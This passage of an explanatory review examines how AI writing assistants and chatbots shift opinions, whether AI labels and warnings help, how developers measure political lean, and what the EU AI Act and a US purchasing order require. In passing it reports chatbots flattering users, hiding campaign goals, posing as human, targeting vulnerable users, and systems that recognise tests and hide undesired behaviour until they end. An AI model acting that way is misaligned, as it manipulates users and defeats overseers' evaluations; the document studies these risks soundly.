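If either of the first two explanations is right, a warning about the assistant doesn't address the cause of the shift, because people are responding to their own essays. If the third is right, people still have the arguments in mind after the warning. The third explanation fits best with the shift among people who accepted no suggested words, although they too may have written about topics the assistant raised. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

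People may also understand a warning and decide the help outweighs the drawbacks. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been produced rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the writers had used AI. Most writers said they would not want this.

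In a second experiment with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues added a pop-up warning that writers had to acknowledge twice. For some writers, it said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. Their result is still discouraging, because a shift in one's own opinion is much harder to notice and correct than an exaggeration in the AI's text, which a writer can delete.

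A regulator could easily require warnings and check that companies display them, and warnings make assistants only slightly less useful. But they did not change the outcome in these two studies. Labels on finished messages can't protect the writer either, because they inform readers after the writer's opinion may have shifted. Williams-Ceci proposes testing warnings that appear alongside each biased suggestion. These would reach people as they decide what to write, although daily users might soon stop reading them.

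### How long the shift lasts

Both studies of attitudes measured only short-term effects. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. They later sent participants an explanation of the results with a balanced overview of the arguments about social media.

The share of the effect that lasts could be higher than the one-seventh that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI conversations, because people tend to be more convinced by arguments they have elaborated on themselves. It could also be lower, because a writer may think about an issue for only a few minutes and then forget it.

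As with chatbots, a single-session experiment can't measure the effect of daily use. Real assistants are usually less opinionated than those in the experiments, but an office worker might see their suggestions every day. A company could measure the long-term effect by turning suggestions off for a random group of consenting users for several months.

### Changing how assistants offer suggestions

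Bhat and colleagues propose several interface changes but did not test them. An assistant could complete a sentence only when its direction is already clear. It could put suggestions that might change the topic or the writer's stance in a sidebar and show them less often. It could also offer several alternatives so that no single one looks like the default.

Assistants could also show suggestions only on request, so that the suggestions don't interrupt people who are still working out what they think. Naaman follows a similar rule, using AI only after he has written down his own thoughts. This probably wouldn't slow writers much. In the 2023 experiment, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions.

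Röttger and colleagues' results give this rule some indirect support. They measured how far AI changed readers' impressions of the writer, averaged over 20 scales of 100 points each. The change was roughly half as large when the model received the writer's full paragraph (6.0 points when asked to improve it, 4.8 when asked to rewrite it) as when it received only bullet points (10.2) or a number showing how much the writer agreed with a proposal (10.5).

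But these writers had all written their own paragraph before they saw the AI's version, and most still preferred the AI's. Writing first doesn't make people reject text that misrepresents them. To test suggestions on request directly, researchers could repeat Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment with an extra group who see suggestions only when they press a key, and compare the groups' changes in attitude.

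Suggesting arguments for both sides may not have a balanced effect, because people don't accept all suggestions equally. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026), 414 people wrote short stories, some with single-word suggestions that either matched stereotypes or challenged them, for example by making a president a woman. In some scenarios, the challenging suggestions led people to write more stories that went against the stereotype. But people overrode these suggestions more often than the stereotypical ones, and stories that went against the stereotype did not outnumber stereotypical stories in any scenario.

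Jakesch and colleagues likewise found that people accepted more suggestions when they agreed with the assistant. With a balanced assistant, writers would probably use the arguments that suited them and write one-sided essays. That is acceptable if the aim is to leave people's opinions as they would have been without the assistant. But a balanced assistant might move people with firm views towards the middle, since suggestions can influence people who don't accept them. Someone would also have to decide what counts as balance on questions where the evidence strongly favours one side.

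Designers could also make suggestions shorter. Baumler and Daumé cite research by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced people's opinions more. A suggestion of two or three words is too short to contain much of an argument, though it can still affect what someone writes.

If the writer has already stated a view, the assistant can try to preserve it. Röttger and colleagues first instructed the assistant to preserve writers' political views, but this did not reliably reduce how much it exaggerated them. They then used readers' ratings to train two models. One predicted how strong a stance readers would see in an AI-written paragraph, and the other used the writer's bullet points to predict how strong a stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. The assistant generated several paragraphs and chose the one whose predicted stance was closest to the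 writer's. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

However, writers preferred the AI's text to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Paragraphs that sounded less extreme also tended to sound less confident and less clear, and writers value confidence and clarity. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to make their assistants less distorting unless someone can avoid this trade-off. The method also only works if the writer's view is known in advance, so it can't help someone who is still forming an opinion.

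Some of these designs would also be easier for outsiders to enforce than others. An inspector could open the program and type a few sentences to see whether suggestions appear only on request. Checking whether the assistant preserves writers' views would require many samples of people's own writing and a trustworthy way to compare them with the AI's versions.

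## Labels that say AI is involved

In the writing experiments, people's opinions shifted just as much when they were warned that an assistant was biased as when they weren't. A simpler label, which EU law now requires for many AI systems, tells people only that they are talking to an AI system or looking at something it produced.

People who favour AI labels expect different things from them. Some hope that readers will trust AI-generated text less. Researchers can test that by asking people to rate the same text with and without a label, although lower trust is an improvement only if the text is unreliable. If the aim is to make readers check claims more carefully, the label should reduce belief in false claims but not in true ones. Others think people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, whatever they do with the information. A label meets that aim if people notice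 it and believe it. It protects people's opinions and preferences only if it reduces how much the AI system changes them.

People who trust labeled content less are not necessarily scrutinizing it more closely. The technology news site The Decoder describes two experiments at the University of Zurich with nearly 2,000 participants. People trusted headlines less when they were labeled "AI-generated" and were less willing to share them, even if the headlines were true or written by a person.

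### Policy messages with and without a label

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether a label weakens persuasion. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

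Support rose by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. The effect was 0.1 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.7 to 2.0). The AI label could therefore have removed up to about a sixth of the shift, but probably not much more. The labels also made no significant difference to participants' ratings of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

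Disbelief doesn't explain this result, since 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group believed what they were told about the author (92.0% of the two groups combined). In the group without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message and only 31% thought an AI had, so the label gave many readers new information. Excluding people who didn't believe their label widened the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. The gap between the AI label and no label stayed close to zero.

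Party, education, experience with AI and knowledge of the policy made no significant difference. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. But a disclosure law would normally leave human-written text unlabelled, so the comparison with unlabelled text is a better guide to what such a law would achieve.

### Labels on chatbots

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Some saw the EU's "AI-generated" label on a card before the conversation and in a banner throughout it. The chatbot shifted the views of people who saw the label by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 points for those who didn't.

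Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but they would have known they were talking to an AI without it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

A basic label also failed in conversations about people's own lives. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk about a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot, their belief that they were in the right, or their willingness to apologise and make amends. That willingness is closer to a preference than a policy opinion is, because it concerns what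 people want to do in their own relationships.

Two other banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These slightly reduced trust but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals for their effect on people's belief that they were right extended beyond the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. Everyone used the flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much it influenced people in the first place.

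Other researchers have compared a chatbot that people knew was AI with one they thought was human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Their confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. The drop did not differ significantly between people who thought they were talking to an AI and those who were told the chatbot was an "expert".

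*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. People's confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

The table shows the effect of the AI label on persuasion, in points on a 100-point scale. A negative figure means people were less persuaded with the AI label.

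| Experiment | AI label compared with | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues, written message | No label | +0.1 (−1.7 to 2.0) |
| Gallegos and colleagues, written message | False "policy expert" label | −1.0 (−2.9 to 0.8) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, conversation | No label | +0.1 (−2.0 to 2.1) |
| Ballot and colleagues, conversation | False claim that the chatbot is human | −5.9 (−9.2 to −2.6) |

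The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, except for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, which is 90%.

### Why the results differ

Ballot and colleagues' result suggests that a chatbot can gain influence by pretending to be a person. That gives anyone running a covert campaign a reason to hide the AI, and lawmakers a reason to ban this deception. The study had no unlabelled group, so it doesn't show that adding a label to an ordinary chatbot would halve its influence.

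The topic may explain why Boissin and colleagues found no such gain. Ballot and colleagues recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and they suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake. They also think distrust of AI may have grown between the two studies. Their participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, which statistically accounted for much of the gap. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been unusually easy to influence.

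Some studies of written text fit the explanation about topics. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, misleading text about economics influenced people whether they thought its author was human or AI. But Noels and colleagues cite a study by Teigen and colleagues in which an AI label could also weaken arguments about policy, so the topic can't be the whole explanation.

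The wording of the label may also matter. Gallegos and colleagues described the model as an "expert", which could have offset some distrust of AI. They also chose policies that few people had firm views on. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a plain label without the word "expert" and still found no effect, but nearly all their participants already knew they were talking to an AI. None of these experiments tested a plain label on a policy message whose source readers would otherwise have gotten wrong.

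Many studies that find an effect measure how people rate a text, not whether it changes their minds. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A note saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced people's interest in the policy, but not their support for it. Everyone read an article and gave their view only afterwards, so the article may not have changed anyone's support. Even so, a researcher who asked only about accuracy might have wrongly concluded that the label protected readers from persuasion.

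Labels seem to work better on misleading images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is real, so a label removes the reason to believe it. A label doesn't affect whether an argument for paying student athletes is sound, because that doesn't depend on who wrote it.

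Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, haven't settled the matter. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises one from 2026, which covers 60 effects from 24 publications on AI-generated misinformation. Labels modestly reduced perceived credibility on average, but the effect varied widely in size. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang's earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments found AI and human sources equally able to change attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on intentions.

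### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, which use them professionally. Its main requirements are:

- **Telling people they are dealing with AI.** Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that users learn this by the first interaction. They needn't do so if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. There is also an exception for some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.
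- **Marking output.** Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. This does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.
- **Labelling deepfakes and some text.** Deployers must disclose deepfakes, with lighter requirements for evidently artistic or satirical works. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
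- **Disclosing emotion recognition.** Deployers must tell people when a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them into categories from biometric data, again with exceptions for law enforcement.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market. The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies needn't label content they published before that date. Only the duty to add machine-readable marking has a transition period, which gives providers of generative systems that were already on the market until 2 December 2026. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

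The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, explains how companies can meet some of these duties. It covers marking by providers and labelling by deployers, and several major AI providers have signed it. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, national authorities will assess these companies individually, and the companies should still expect to benchmark their approach against the code. The code doesn't cover the separate duty to tell chatbot users that they are talking to AI.

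A chatbot operator can easily meet a duty to tell users they are talking to AI, and an inspector can check compliance by opening the chatbot. Labelling rules for published text are harder to enforce, because rewriting a passage can remove a hidden mark, and an outsider can't easily tell whether an editor reviewed an article carefully or merely approved it. Labels can also hurt honest publishers by making accurate text seem less reliable.

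The exceptions leave much of writing assistants' influence outside these rules. An office worker who accepts a few suggested phrases in an email is not publishing AI-generated news, and some tools that suggest them may count as standard editing aids. Even with a clear notice, the worker would learn only that the suggestions come from AI, which they already know.

### Knowing that it is AI and knowing what it wants you to think

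An AI label can serve people's right to know even if it doesn't affect persuasion. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the label corrected a mistake that 39% of readers would otherwise have made. Someone who objects to discussing their health with a machine can end the conversation once they know they are talking to one. Experiments can't measure that choice if they make the conversation compulsory, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did by requiring at least two exchanges with the chatbot.

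A third group in the experiment saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, which named the policy it would promote and told it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide its goal. The chatbot shifted this group's views by 6.3 points, about half as much as with the AI label alone. These participants mentally argued back more, considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

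The experiment doesn't show which part of the disclosure caused the effect, and the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. This safeguard also depends on the campaign disclosing its real instructions. The flattery warnings in Ibrahim and colleagues' study had a much smaller effect, perhaps because people find it easier to resist an argument from a campaign than reassurance that they were right.

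Article 50 doesn't require companies to disclose a system's instructions or political leanings. Another EU regulation makes political advertisers name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't cover AI chatbots. A campaign could therefore meet Article 50's disclosure rule for chatbots by telling users that they are talking to AI, while instructing the chatbot to hide which side it is on.

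## Disclosing a model's own opinions

An AI label doesn't tell readers which side the AI favours. A campaign can reveal that by showing people its chatbot's instructions. But an ordinary chatbot may favour some positions only because of how its developer trained it, so there may be no such instructions to show. Someone would first have to find out which way it leans. (A model's "opinion" here means the position its answers tend to favour, whether or not it has anything like beliefs.)

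Developers can disclose a model's opinions in three ways, or train the model to keep them to itself.

| Approach | What the user learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its view when it gives advice | Which option it favours in this case | Whether that view also shaped its choice of facts |
| The developer publishes measured leanings | How the model did on a set of test questions | How it leans on this user's question, in this user's words |
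| The developer publishes its rules and system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) | How the developer wants the model to behave | How it does behave, and what other companies have told it to do |
| The model withholds its opinions | That it won't take sides openly | Any lean in what it includes and how it frames the issue |

### The rules developers publish

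Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules telling their models to be reticent about politics. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for "professional reticence" about Claude's own opinions on issues such as abortion. Claude can still explain the arguments, and should make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty, so Claude may decline to give its view on abortion but shouldn't offer something noncommittal as if that were its view. Anthropic is cautious because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

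OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version, outlined in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". The later wording seems more sensible, because a model that corrects a false belief may change someone's mind without having an agenda.

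These rules are only defaults for many products. Businesses that build on Claude can turn off its balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example to help people practise debating. They can also keep their instructions confidential, although Claude mustn't deny that they exist. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages but doesn't require outside developers to follow the principles OpenAI sets for its own products. Someone who has read the published rules may therefore be using a product that works differently.

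Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against such rules, with language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions.

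### Why different tests find different leanings

The simplest way to measure a model's political lean is to give it a questionnaire. The result depends heavily on which answers the tester allows and how the tester records them. Suppose a model is 52% likely to choose the left-wing answer to each of 50 questions and 48% likely to choose the right-wing one. If the tester records only the most likely answer to each question, the model appears to be extremely left-wing. If the tester asks each question many times and counts the answers, the model appears almost balanced. If the tester lets the model decline to answer, it may appear to have no opinions.

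OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow slice of everyday use. OpenAI instead wrote about 500 open-ended questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while a charged one begins by declaring that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

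- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other without being asked to;
- refusing political questions without a valid reason.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. One of the five kinds of bias measured is going along with the user, so this doesn't prove that the models hold liberal views. A model that agrees with every user has no consistent lean, but it can still push each user further in the direction they already favour.

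OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The company attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. If only one response in a thousand answered such a question, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that a tenth of those answers showed signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a different method. The tester makes the same request from two opposing sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. A grader then checks whether the model helped both sides equally, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The scores for even-handedness were:

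| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt that tells them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

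Claude was also grading itself and its competitors. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The models' agreement shows that they apply the criteria consistently, but both could miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

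A model can score high for even-handedness without balancing each answer. A model that writes equally strong essays for and against rent control gets full marks, but a user who asks for only one of them reads only one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 35% of its answers. That is reasonable when many of the requests are for persuasive essays, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would influence a particular person.

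OpenAI's measure also discourages models from disclosing their policy preferences. It counts personal political opinions as bias, so a model that states its preference scores worse than an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

Both tests cover politics, mainly in the United States, and Anthropic's evaluates only one reply at a time. Neither measures which choice a model tends to favor when someone asks whether to leave a partner or quit a job, though such advice is more closely related to what people want from their own lives.

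### What independent researchers have found

Users' impressions are less favourable than the companies' scores. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result.

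This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because a model can help both parties equally well and still sound left-wing when it answers an open question. Impressions are also an imperfect measure, because an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who has the facts wrong. A company that adjusted its model until nobody complained could therefore make it less accurate.

The companies also have a commercial reason to report low bias. According to Fortune (2025), complaints about bias can become a serious business risk, and US government purchasing rules add to the pressure. Anthropic has published its test questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test. OpenAI has published its definitions and some examples.

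### Whether noticing a lean protects people

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024; final version published in conference proceedings in July 2025) reports an experiment on how a model's hidden political lean affects people. The researchers randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the versions with hidden instructions and told participants nothing about them.

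Participants did two tasks, exchanging at least three messages with the model in each. In one, they gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (marriage that is harder to end), before and after asking the model about them. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version.

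The biased models influenced people in both tasks, including people from the opposing party. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. All four shifts differed significantly from those in the neutral group. On the obscure topics, the liberal model reduced both parties' support for conservative topics compared with the neutral model, and the conservative model reduced both parties' support for liberal ones. But the liberal model didn't significantly increase either party's support for liberal topics, and the conservative model increased support for conservative topics only among Democrats, perhaps because Republicans already agreed.

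Afterwards, 54% of those who had used a biased model said that it was biased. People who noticed the bias shifted their opinions and budgets about as much as people who didn't. This is weak evidence against disclosure, because nobody had told them that the model was biased. They may also have noticed the bias because the model had pushed them hard, which would hide any protection that noticing gave them. Fisher and colleagues add that the groups may have been too small to detect a difference.

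Fisher and colleagues found some signs that people who said they knew more about AI were less affected. They recommend educating users, but say the result needs further testing. The clearest sign came from Democrats on one kind of topic, and people who know about AI may differ from others in many ways.

Warning people about biased writing assistants didn't help them, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved a campaign chatbot's effect by showing people its instructions. People could tell from the instructions which arguments to doubt, which they couldn't do from a published even-handedness score of 94%. Such a score would probably protect individual readers less than a specific disclosure would, though none of these experiments tested a score.

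### Stating an opinion or keeping quiet

A model could make that statement itself. Someone who asks for help with a budget could learn that the model favours spending more on schools and read its other suggestions with that in mind. Many people would welcome this. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion, compared with about 6% when they were learning about an unfamiliar topic.

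One objection is that people may adopt the opinion because they think the model knows best. The evidence for this is mixed. Gallegos and colleagues found that attributing a policy message to an "expert AI model" did not make it more persuasive. But their readers saw a single message, whereas some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study treated the chatbot as an authority on their lives. A bare opinion could persuade those users more than an argument would. The model could reduce this risk by setting out the considerations first and giving its view only if the user still wants it.

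A model's stated opinion may also not reliably predict its other answers. Training shapes the stated opinion too, and a model can claim to be undecided while presenting mostly one side's facts. Developers could test this by asking a model for its view on each topic and comparing the answer with how well it argues for each side. Neither company's 2025 post includes that comparison.

A model's refusal to take sides may reveal little about its political lean. Fisher and colleagues' neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in the Political Compass, a popular political questionnaire, and its other answers placed it near the centre. Yet on the topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The model may have had a lean that the questionnaire missed, or people may have changed their minds because they learned about the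 topics. One topic was the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking, which people may simply have liked once they knew what it did.

When a model does lean one way, withholding its opinions doesn't remove the lean from its framing. In the budget conversations, the biased and neutral models used persuasion techniques such as repetition and appeals to authority about equally often, but they emphasised different things. The conservative model talked more about security, and the liberal one more about fairness. That emphasis could have remained even if a user had asked the model to keep its opinions to itself.

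Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for several traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This training could make the model more balanced, or it could just make its lean harder to spot. The paired requests help distinguish these outcomes because they compare the quality of the help each side gets, but they would miss a model that favors one side in the considerations it raises when the user hasn't taken a side.

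### The US rule for government purchases

In the United States, disclosure is one way for companies to meet the ideological neutrality rule in Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't apply to models that companies sell to the public.

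*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, on how agencies must apply the order. It repeats the order's ban on developers intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A developer can therefore bring a model with a deliberate lean into compliance by disclosing that lean to users. According to the website PolicyRisk, vendors can show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation.

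Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They may ask for more if they think they need it, including system prompts and the results of bias tests such as paired requests. An agency can therefore buy a model without seeing any measurement of its political lean. The memo also doesn't define what score would count as neutral.

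The word "intentionally" leaves another gap because it excludes a lean that a model picked up from its training data without the developer intending it. The memo says models must be neutral, nonpartisan tools, but an agency would need test results to know whether they are.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the requirements. Where practicable, agencies must also add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and may charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

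When a government decides what counts as neutral, vendors selling to it might slant their models to please it. The White House's summary gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts AI, so a vendor might lean the other way. Publishing the test questions along with the scores would make such a slant easier for outsiders to detect.

Still, a large buyer can use disclosures in ways that most individuals can't. An agency can compare several vendors' documents, run its own paired requests and choose a different vendor. An office worker has to use whatever model her employer has chosen, and someone asking a question on a government website may not know which model is answering. The memo suggests that agencies may want extra documentation for models that the public uses, but it doesn't require them to share it with the public.

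## The EU ban on manipulative AI techniques

Disclosure helps only people who notice it and can act on it. A ban can also protect people who don't or can't, because companies must change a prohibited system or keep it off the market. Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act contains two bans on harmful influence, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Point (a) covers manipulative techniques, and point (b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

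Point (a) applies only if all of the following are true:

- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. In the Act, this means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
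- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.
- A plausible causal link runs from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

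Commercial products nearly always meet the condition about the market. The ban covers companies that develop a system and companies that use it professionally, with no exemption for free open-source systems. The Commission expects makers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation. Someone who privately uses a chatbot to guilt-trip a relative has no duties under the Act, but the chatbot's provider still does.

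### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique. According to the European Commission, subliminal techniques influence people without their being aware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. A system might flash images too quickly for anyone to notice, or hide words under other sounds. The Commission also lists misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another.

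The evidence that hidden stimuli work is weak. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, describe a 1957 experiment in which the phrase "Eat popcorn" flashed on a cinema screen for 1/3000 of a second at a time. Popcorn sales supposedly rose by 57.7%, but researchers have often challenged the result. In a later experiment, people learned the tricks of a magic box better when a tutoring program flashed the correct answers for about 33 milliseconds. Zhong and colleagues think AI could make such techniques more effective by adjusting them to each person's perception, but they found no concrete evidence that any system had done so.

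Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. The European Commission's examples are highly persuasive messages tailored to an individual and background sounds that make users anxious. The ban can apply even if people notice the influence, because they may be unable to resist it.

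The Commission reads "purposefully" as covering manipulative techniques that no human planned, although the word suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation. A system may, for instance, learn such techniques because its training data contained many examples of them or because they earned high ratings in RLHF. This reading could cover the chatbot that learned to target vulnerable users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm, but it gives no clear test of when a learned habit is incidental. For example, a company and an authority could disagree over whether flattery is a by-product of training a pleasant chatbot or something the training rewarded.

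Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. An example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. The Commission would usually exempt a chatbot's accidental factual errors if the provider has warned users, added safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The last condition is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because people also ask it about those subjects.

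The Commission also treats a system as deceptive if it learns to recognise tests and hides undesired behaviour until they are over. Such a system could pass a manipulation test before release and then manipulate its users.

### Distorting a decision

A company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, if its system has that effect or is likely to. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The provider may have meant only to make them healthier, but the ban applies if they are likely to follow this advice and suffer serious health problems, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions. An authority can act before anyone is harmed, since it needs to establish only that the harm is likely.

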